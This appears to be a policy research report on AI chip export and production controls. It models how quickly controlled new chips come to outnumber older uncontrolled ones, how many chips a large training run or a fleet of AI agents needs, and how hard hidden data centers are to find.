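Most of the results so far assume that AI chip production keeps growing. A forecast that growth will "slow" can mean that factory output grows more slowly, stays flat, falls or stops. If output grows more slowly or stays flat, new chips still become a majority of the stock within two years. A steep fall could delay that by years, and a complete stop would prevent it.

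### Four paths for chip output

Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3. Last year's output was then 2 units, or two-thirds of the stock. A control begins today, and nobody retires a chip. Let u be last year's output divided by the stock, and let A be all output since the control began, counted in multiples of last year's output. Then:

share of the stock made since the control began = u × A ÷ (1 + u × A)

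If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, A is 2.5 after one year and 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 after two, so new chips make up 63% and then 85% of the stock. If output stays flat, A equals the number of years, and the shares are 40% and 57%. New chips make up half of the stock when A reaches 1/u, which is 1.5 in this example. If output drops by three-quarters and stays there, A grows by only 0.25 a year, so reaching half takes six years.

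| Yearly output | New share after 1 year | After 2 years | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 63% | 85% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 46% | 67% | 13 months | 5.4 years |
| Stays flat | 40% | 57% | 18 months | 13.5 years |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 25% | 40% | 3 years | 27 years |
| Falls by three-quarters, then stays flat | 14% | 25% | 6 years | 54 years |
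| Stops | 0% | 0% | Never | Never |

If growth falls from 2.5-fold to none, the halfway point comes only 11 months later, but the 90% point comes 11 years later. Steady high output is therefore enough for control over most compute, but control over nearly all of it requires growth.

Even if yearly output stops growing, new chips still quickly become a large share of the total stock, because earlier rapid growth left factories whose output is large compared with the chips already installed. If the stock had been growing only 1.2-fold a year, last year's output would be a sixth of it, and at that flat rate new chips would take six years to make up half the total.

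This advantage fades if the plateau lasts. After five flat years the stock would be 13 units, and a control that began then would need six and a half years to cover half of it. On a plateau, each year of delay moves the halfway point back by two years, because the control starts a year later and then takes a year longer to get there. Under steady growth, each year of delay moves it back by only one year. This problem affects tamper-proof hardware most, since it may not be widely used until the 2030s.

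Retirement again matters more when turnover is slow. If chips last five years on average, new chips reach 90% of the stock after 6.5 years of flat output, compared with 13.5 years without retirement. If output falls by three-quarters, they reach half the stock after about four years instead of six. If owners instead ran their old chips until they failed, at a rate of 5% a year, reaching half after the same fall would take just over five years.

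### The same cases with 2026 figures

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold yearly growth. At that rate, the last year's output was about 19 million of the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, or about 62% of the stock, slightly less than in the example. The table assumes that a control on all new chips began in mid-2026.

| Yearly output after mid-2026 | New chips by mid-2028 (H100-equivalents) | New share in mid-2027 | New share in mid-2028 |
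|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 167 million | 61% | 84% |
| Grows 1.3-fold a year | 57 million | 44% | 65% |
| Stays flat | 38 million | 38% | 55% |
| Falls by three-quarters | 10 million | 13% | 24% |
| Stops | None | 0% | 0% |

With the real figures, new chips would take six and a half years to reach half after a three-quarters fall, only slightly longer than the six years in the example.

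"Flat" here means that each year's output equals the previous year's total. Output rose throughout that year, so by the end of it factories were producing chips at well above the year's average rate. If they kept to their mid-2026 pace, new chips would make up 46% of the stock after one year and 63% after two.

Smuggling and Chinese production reduce how much of a slowdown the argument can withstand. With the middle values from the earlier worked example, flat output would bring the *controllable* share to 51% after two years, barely a majority. A fall in output could also widen the gap in coverage, since Chinese factories serve a largely separate market and might not slow with the others. If controlled output fell by three-quarters and Chinese output held steady, China's share of new chips would rise from 4% to about 14%.

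### Is spending about to level off?

Chip output, measured in computing power, depends on how much companies spend and how much computing power each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, output would grow about 30% a year even if spending stayed flat, and spending would have to fall about 23% a year to keep output level.

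Spending shows little sign of levelling off yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital expenditure of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole and said that 2027 would be higher. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion in 2027 is likely.

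Even spending of $1 trillion would probably be a slowdown. It would be about 37% more than in 2026, and with 30% more computing per dollar, output would grow about 1.8-fold. New chips would still make up just over half of the stock after a year. These figures are rough, because other companies also buy chips and not all capital spending goes on them. At Google, for instance, about 35% of spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers and the rest to servers and networking equipment.

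The companies' capital spending is using up the cash they generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Fitzgerald's figures for that quarter show that Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow (the cash from operations left after capital spending). Over the previous 12 months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down 70% from a year before. Further growth will depend more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds in less time than it takes to finish a data center.

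*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes investors' mixed reactions to the October results. Alphabet had the worst trading day in its history, losing almost 13% of its value, and Amazon fell by about 7%. Microsoft rose by about 4%, despite spending $45 billion in the quarter. Alphabet's fall is weak evidence that investors are turning against AI spending, because its search business had also grown more slowly than analysts expected. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

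A drop in demand also looks unlikely in the near term. Rents for AI chips rose during 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that a shortage is probably near if demand trends continue, especially demand for AI agents that work with long documents and histories. Google had also made $924 billion of purchase commitments by the end of September. These cover several years and include more than chips, but they would make it expensive for Google to stop buying suddenly.

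Growth becomes much harder to sustain towards 2030. If AI capital spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 and kept growing 70% a year, it would be about $5 trillion in 2030, or about 4% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers have so far grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of existing compute, and that within about five years they could use up most of their room to increase that share. After that, continuing to grow fourfold a year would require world AI spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

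Slower growth before 2030 is therefore the most likely of the four cases, though an AI-driven economic boom could prevent it. Slower compute growth might also slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

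If the model is right, a slowdown would delay dangerous AI systems as well as the spread of controlled chips, so the controls might lose little in practice. But the model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute, and it rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more chips. If that process occurred, dangerous systems could arrive as early as they would have without the slowdown, while controlled chips spread more slowly.

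### What will factories and power plants allow?

Shortages of parts limit how fast output can grow, but they do not usually make it fall, because a factory that cannot meet demand runs at full capacity.

The main constraint on AI chip production has already changed once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the shortage of late 2024 and early 2025 to advanced packaging. As TSMC expanded its packaging plants, high-bandwidth memory became the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. All three big memory makers had effectively sold out, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

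Analysts' estimates compiled by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity roughly doubled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, so each packaged wafer delivered about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. If that growth continued and memory kept up, output would grow about 1.3-fold a year even without new packaging capacity.

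Memory makers have been cautious about expanding. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports that Micron could meet only about half to two-thirds of its key customers' expected demand. An analyst it cites expects the high-bandwidth memory market to grow fourfold, to more than $100 billion, by 2030. If counted from 2025, that is only about 1.3-fold growth a year in dollars. The market has recently grown much faster, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 by Micron's estimates.

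Unmet demand also protects output from a mild downturn. Taken at face value, Micron's figures mean that its key customers' demand could fall by a third to a half before its sales to them shrank. The real margin is probably smaller, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

Logic dies have been less of a problem. The four largest American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI expects logic supply to tighten as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced.

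Electricity is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the compute used for each leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chipmaking or energy. Experts disagree about whether this growth can last, especially after 2030. Epoch AI notes that chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot power them, so a power shortage would slow the arrival of new chips. Because leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, a shortage would also encourage owners to switch off old chips to free up power for new ones, so turnover would slow less than growth.

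Long construction times may slow growth before any absolute limit does. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results. A large data center takes one to two years to build, a major factory upgrade about two, and a new leading-edge chip factory four to five. As projects grew, investors would wait longer to learn whether each round of spending had paid off. On this reasoning, a single developer's trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, which implies that compute spending grows about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

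So far this forecast has been too pessimistic about OpenAI, whose president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. But delays are starting to appear, and Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-center capacity.

### How far could output fall?

A fall of three-quarters would have no precedent in the chip industry as a whole. Its worst year was 2001, after the dot-com boom, when world sales fell by about a third. They fell by roughly a tenth in 2009, 2019 and 2023. If spending on AI chips fell by a third and then levelled off, while each dollar bought 30% more computing, the first year's output would be only 13% lower. If output then stayed at that level, new chips would still make up half the stock after about 21 months.

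Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly AI chip sales fell by a third between spring 2022 and early 2023, from about 226,000 chips to 152,000. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter still rose by 28%, because H100s were replacing much slower A100s. The fall in sales reflected a change of chip generation as much as a downturn, and few new chips improve on their predecessors as much as the H100 did.

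The market for AI chips could still fall further than the chip industry as a whole ever has, because it depends on a few very large buyers who all hope for the same returns and might cut back together if those returns disappointed. But to reduce output by three-quarters within a year, they would have to cut spending by about 80%, assuming performance per dollar improves at its usual rate. Chipmakers would probably lower their prices long before that, so output would fall by less than spending. A drop in output of a quarter to a half is believable in a bad crash, and it would put the halfway point two to three years away.

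War or a blockade around Taiwan is the most plausible cause of a sudden collapse in chip production. Most of TSMC's plants are on the island, although it is also building in the United States, Japan and Germany. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so output could stay low for much of the six years in the example. The controlling states would also lose most of the production they control, while Chinese factories might still be running.

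### The paradox of a deliberate halt

Governments could also stop production under an agreement to slow AI down. This would be easier than most arms-control tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could enforce a limit on how many chips a plant makes, and that satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a plant had shut down.

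An agreement that stops chip production also stops the growth that would have made older chips a shrinking share of total compute. Governments are then left only with tracking chips already sold, which *The Closing Window* (2026) describes as the harder job.

Suppose production stops at the end of 2026, when the stock is about 50 million H100-equivalents and no control covers any of it. The uncontrolled share stays at 100%, and the stock shrinks only as chips fail. If 5% of the remaining chips fail each year, 60% will still work after ten years and 36% after twenty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* envisages a pause that could last decades, so failures would eventually reduce the stock during the pause, but very slowly.

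If factories instead keep making 30 million H100-equivalents a year, all under a control, then after ten years controlled chips make up 86% of a stock of 350 million, ignoring retirement. The same 50 million uncontrolled chips exist in both cases, so the halt does not reduce what somebody could do with a hidden cluster of old chips. The halt does prevent the production of 300 million more chips, which would be dangerous if the control failed or a government left the agreement.

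This may be why few proposals rely on a halt. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. One is the superintelligence agreement, which would track new chips and halt production at any plant whose output could not be tracked.

Governments could reduce the problem by introducing the control first and halting production later. If a control covered every new chip from January 2027 and output grew 2.5-fold a year, a halt two years later would freeze the controlled share of compute at 84%. But by then the world would have more than six times as much compute as when the control began.

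Another possibility is to keep the total constant and make owners trade in old chips for new ones. At 10 million H100-equivalents a year, a third of the 2026 output, factories could replace all 50 million in five years. This would work for chips whose owners had declared them, but anyone hiding a cluster would not hand it in.

If only the controlling states stopped making chips, they would be worse off than if they had continued, because every new chip would come from outside their control. China made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If its output doubled every year while everyone else's stopped, chips made in China after 2026 would outnumber the 50 million older H100-equivalents during 2031. If Chinese output stayed flat, those newer chips would make up about a fifth of the stock after ten years.

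## Do chips made before the controls still matter?

Existing chips keep working whether or not production continues. If the world's stock grows from 50 million H100-equivalents to 500 million, the original chips make up only a tenth of the total but still amount to 50 million H100-equivalents. That number falls only as chips fail or are retired, which takes years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers the objection that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. It does not dispute this, but argues that risk "derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". Whether that is right depends on what a control is for and on how many chips a dangerous project would need.

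### How many chips does a large training run need?

AI developers usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

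An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average half that speed. The number needed to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 12,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 0.02% of the stock expected at the end of 2026. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $375 million.

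It is optimistic to assume that the chips would run at half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the same run would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents. But a group willing to spend a year on the 8-bit run would need only about 3,300.

The calculation covers a single successful run and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before it. A hidden group might also lack Anthropic's methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. The strongest models may also need more than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5, and a run of that size would take about 35,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days.

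Even so, a tiny share of the stock can be enough. China's pre-control A100s, about 63,000 H100-equivalents, made up only about 2% of the compute available to its companies at the end of 2025. If they all still worked and one project could gather them, they could complete two or three runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. (The figure would be five, but A100s cannot train in the 8-bit format, which halves their speed.)

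### A lead or a limit?

Some controls are meant to keep one group of countries ahead of another, while others are meant to stop anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Suppose somebody hides 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and never adds to them, while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 50 million | 313 million |
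| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Hidden share | 2% | 0.3% |
| Runs of 10²⁶ operations the hidden chips could complete in 100 days | About 80 | About 80 |
| Models as capable as a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations | About 80 | About 750 |

The hidden chips matter less over time to anyone who wants to keep a lead (third row), but they are a growing danger for anyone who wants to enforce a limit (last row). The last row uses an estimate, cited in the draft agreement, that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the hidden group can learn those methods, the danger from its chips grows faster than their share declines.

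Aarne and Petrie think a lead is enough because the largest developers should stay ahead and can use their models to build defences. Lennart Heim's reasoning is much the same. Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments probably need to control only the moving frontier and can drop fixed limits on capability.

The superintelligence agreement gives reasons to doubt that defence will keep up. It predicts that AI will make some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would win in the end, attackers may get a capable model before hospitals, banks and power grids have prepared for it.

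Neither side can settle this with data, because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model takes. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that this depends on where the more dangerous capabilities appear, since the strongest models still need larger runs. The question is easier for export controls on China. Their main aim is a lead, so chips made before the controls matter less each year. That reasoning doesn't apply to a worldwide ban on certain kinds of training.

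### Counting existing chips, or gathering them up

Aarne and Petrie would add inspections of randomly chosen sites to their census and partial retrofit, to check that the registered owner still had the chips and had not built them into an undeclared cluster. They suggest requiring registration even for fairly small holdings. A registry costs little to run, and governments could later tighten the rules for registered chips if small clusters proved more dangerous than expected.

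They concede that a census could never rule out a secret government data center, partly because governments can press companies to falsify records. They expect the missing compute to shrink until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming cards, which they would probably exempt. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because gaming cards are spread across millions of homes, while 12,000 missing data-center chips could all be in one building.

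The draft agreement goes much further and would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

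The drafters reject voluntary declaration because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations soonest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding clusters above this size |
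|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

At the sizes shown, each deadline falls at about the time a prohibited run could finish. Some clusters between those sizes could finish well before their deadline. For example, a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in just over two days, but inspectors would have ten days to find it. The schedule also conflicts with the agreement's main text, which gives countries only 120 days to gather all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

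The same agreement would track new chips from memory production to installation in a declared site, so that none went missing during the search for old ones.

### Why hidden chips escape first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the tracking of new ones. Tracking keeps working because inspectors follow each chip from the factory, whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. But a lower limit makes stealing chips in transit more worthwhile. Eventually, it could also make secret chip factories practical, though these would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

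Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which leave less evidence. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower is unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container.

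Electricity records also make small data centers harder to identify than large ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much too.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one test, in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may do better. But agencies may also do worse against owners who try to hide their data centers, since the test included no such owners.

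Whether old chips can defeat an agreement therefore depends heavily on its training limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set such a limit. Two set it at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵, and the superintelligence agreement at 10²⁴.

| Training compute (operations) | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 120,000 | Hard to conceal |
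| 10²⁶ | 12,000 | Mostly visible to satellites unless the owner conceals it |
| 10²⁵ | 1,200 | Looks like many ordinary buildings |
| 10²⁴ | 120 | Fits in roughly one shipping container |

Limits tend to move down this table over time. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, according to IT之家. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 12,000 H100-equivalents today will take 1,200 in about two years and 120 in about four. A single discovery could speed this up. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The agreement would therefore restrict research into better training methods, though its drafters admit this is normally a bad idea.

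### Four ways to deal with old chips

Governments can update old chips, retrofit them, buy them or wait for them to wear out.

| Method | Which chips it reaches | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Recent chips whose owners install it | Months | Owners can refuse, and a capable state could probably defeat it |
| Retrofit | Registered chips, mainly in large data centers | 1 to 4 years | Easier to remove than a built-in control |
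| Buy-back | Chips whose owners are willing to sell | Up to about 2 years for small clusters | Anyone hiding chips has no reason to sell |
| Waiting for retirement | All of them, eventually | Decades | Hidden chips stay usable in the meantime |

Firmware updates are the fastest option. The draft agreement suggests bundling location tracking with security patches, so owners who refuse tracking also miss the patches. This might persuade a small company, but the drafters expect it to have little effect on a state.

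The drafters think retrofitting chips would take one to two years if governments were already tracking them. Forecasting AI Futures cites an estimate of two to four years for fitting the extra hardware, and estimates that replacing the computing capacity of major data centers would take perhaps three to five. Either method would cover most of the world's compute, because most of it is in large data centers, but governments would first have to find the chips.

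Buy-backs have received little attention. Under the draft agreement, governments could buy chips or offer benefits, such as cheap electricity, to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody could repair them in secret. The drafters think these payments would work best for clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents or fewer.

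Buying the entire stock of AI chips expected at the end of 2026 would cost about $900 billion at the B300's price per unit of computing speed, or $1.6 trillion at the H100's. The US government could force owners to sell, since the Constitution lets it take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, but it would still need to know who the owners were.

**Waiting** works if only the older chips' share of the total stock matters, because growth in the total does most to shrink that share. It is almost useless under a fixed limit. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, a hidden pool of 1 million H100-equivalents would take about 86 years to fall below the 12,000 needed for one large run. Chips would probably fail faster as they aged, but even if 20% of the remainder failed each year, it would take 20 years.

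The first three methods can reduce the number of uncontrolled chips by tens of millions. They work worst on chips whose owners are hiding them, and those chips matter most to a fixed limit.

### Are scattered chips too hard to combine?

Defenders of production controls can reply that leftover chips are harmless because they are scattered. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center. Aarne and Petrie think training very powerful models across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

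They are probably right about home computers, but a hidden project would not have to be that scattered. Twelve sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would have enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and each could pass for an ordinary commercial building. Aarne and Petrie treat training across several data centers as uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten count training methods that need less communication as one of the trends that make limits harder to enforce. The built-in controls that Aarne and Petrie propose could probably detect and block such training, but old chips lack them.

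The draft agreement tries to keep permitted clusters too small to be worth combining. It limits their memory as well as their speed, and treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work together. At 16 H100-equivalents per site, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 750 sites. Each extra site needs equipment and people, and increases the chance that somebody will report the run. Having to spread chips across sites is therefore a serious obstacle for a criminal group or a small company, but much less of one for a government that can run a dozen secret buildings.

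A government might use declared chips instead of hidden ones. If it expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The drafters acknowledge this danger. Destroying existing chips and chip factories could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but the drafters chose to keep both so that people could keep using today's AI systems.

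## Does the argument hold for inference and test-time compute?

Someone who holds uncontrolled chips can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the trained file, without training anything themselves. Older chips are better suited to parts of this work than to training, which counts against the argument for controlling production. But for running AI agents on long tasks, the newest chips have a much larger advantage than their rated speeds suggest.

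### How chips run a model

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, but inference divides into many small jobs. Two servers in different countries can handle separate requests without exchanging any data, as long as each has its own copy of the model. Inference needs fast links only between chips that run the same copy together.

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI calculated how long Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), takes to process a prompt and write a reply on a rack of 72 GB200 chips running at their full rated speeds. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. In the second stage, decoding, the chips write the reply one token at a time and read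 the model's weights from memory again for each token. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so each pass takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A 1,000-token reply therefore takes almost 0.9 seconds, though its arithmetic takes less than a millisecond.

Decoding therefore depends mainly on memory speed, and older and weaker chips lag less in memory speed than in arithmetic speed. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has about a third of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed but about 60% of its memory speed. The contrast is greater for Nvidia's H20, which has slow arithmetic and fast memory.

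Reading every weight to produce one person's token is wasteful, so operators serve many people at once, and each pass produces a token for all of them. On the GB200 rack, total output rises until about 870 people share it. Each person also needs memory for the key-value cache, the model's working record of their conversation. Long coding sessions can easily reach 128,000 tokens. On Epoch AI's figures, a conversation of that length needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so older servers soon run out of memory as more people share them.

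| | Server with 8 H100s | Rack with 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 gigabytes | 13,400 gigabytes |
| Share taken up by one copy of Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 4% |
| Memory left over, per chip | 18 gigabytes | 179 gigabytes |
| Conversations of 128,000 tokens that fit | 31 | About 2,900 |

A GB200 has ten times as much free memory as an H100 in this comparison, though it is only about 2.5 times as fast. Spreading one copy of the model over several H100 servers would free up memory, but the chips would then have to exchange data over slower links. A smaller model would also narrow the gap. MiniMax M3 has 428 billion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, and at the same precision it would fill only a third of the H100 server's memory.

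### How many agents can older chips run?

Nvidia has published results from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how many agents a system can run at once while keeping each one acceptably fast. At the least demanding level, 95% of replies must start within 10 seconds, and about three-quarters must arrive at 30 tokens a second or faster. With the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, one H200 supports 1.4 agents and one GB300 supports 57.5.

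Chips totalling 12,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a GB300 as about 2.5, so either 12,000 H200s or about 4,800 GB300s would provide that much rated speed.

| | 12,000 H200s | 4,800 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| Agents running at once | 16,800 | 276,000 |
| Copies of the model, with one per server or rack | 1,500 | 67 |
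| Agents per copy | 11 | About 4,100 |
| Power drawn while running | 6.5 megawatts | 4.5 megawatts |

The older chips are still useful. Running day and night, their 16,800 agents would work as many hours a week as about 70,000 full-time employees, although the quality of the work varies. But at the same rated speed, the newer chips run 16 times as many agents.

Memory probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 gigabytes at four bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the weights leave little room for the agents' records. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so the model would not fit.

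China's pre-control A100s amount to about 63,000 H100-equivalents. If they ran agents as well as H200s with the same total speed, they could support about 88,000 agents. This estimate is probably too high for any A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

The gap between old and new chips varies with the test. Epoch AI's performance index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 for agentic work, while the AA-AgentPerf figures put it at 41 times an H200. SemiAnalysis measured a difference of up to 55-fold between the H100 and the GB200 rack when each user received 75 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis runs its own tests, so its larger figure is not simply a product of Nvidia's interest in making its latest chips look good. Old servers do worst when replies must be fast, because they take much longer to read the weights for each token. The gap is smaller for work that can wait, such as summarising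 documents overnight.

### How quickly does agent capacity turn over?

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates the world's capacity to run agents. It combines chip sales data with the performance index, so that each chip counts for the agentic work it can do instead of its rated speed. On this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The chips added that year could therefore do about 2.3 times as much agentic work per H100-equivalent as the chips already sold.

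The turnover formula works the same way for agent capacity as for computing speed. The middle row uses Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from May 2026, of how fast the world's token supply grows if the model and conversation length stay the same.

| What the measure counts | Growth per year | New chips reach 50% | New chips reach 90% | New share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing speed | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 2.4 years | 85% |
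| Tokens from a fixed large model | 3.4-fold | 7 months | 1.9 years | 91% |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years | 95% |

Better software would not change these shares if it sped up every chip equally. But engineers optimize mostly for the newest chips, so software probably makes the share of older chips shrink slightly faster.

Li expects growth to slow. Much of the recent gain came from newer chips, and part of that came from moving from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks, a change designers cannot easily repeat every year. The next generation may still bring a large improvement. Nvidia advertises gains of up to 30-fold on agentic coding from preview tests of its Vera Rubin racks, though these are the seller's best-case figures and a poor guide to average performance.

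A slowdown in growth would make little difference in the first two years. If agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the first year of a control and only 2.5-fold in the second, new chips would still provide 91% of capacity at the end of the second year.

### Does test-time compute strengthen the case for controls?

The argument holds for test-time compute, according to Lennart Heim in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. A model that used to reply in one second might now take ten, and nobody else can use the chips it runs on during that time. So a developer with too few chips might serve 1 million people instead of 10 million. It would then earn less revenue, collect less data, and have less to spend on chips for its next model.

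Heim added that extra compute gives a company more AI "employees" to work on its research. He also thought that restricting high-bandwidth memory would hurt deployment more than training, because deployment generally needs more memory. The arithmetic of decoding supports this view.

In the same conversation, Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, suggested that this changes the purpose of export controls. When training was the main concern, a government could say which kinds of AI it did not want a rival to build. Once the concern is whether a country has enough chips to run models for many purposes, controls become more about that country's general productivity.

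Miller also said that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which was awkward for Heim's side. The lower prices suggested either that Chinese companies had enough chips or that demand was weak. Chinese companies have since reported serious shortages, so the low prices probably reflected weak demand at the time.

AI use has also moved in the direction Heim expected. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agent tasks now dominate commercial inference. Nvidia estimates that a single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Long conversations also reduce the number of tokens chips can produce. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Rough indicators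 suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply.

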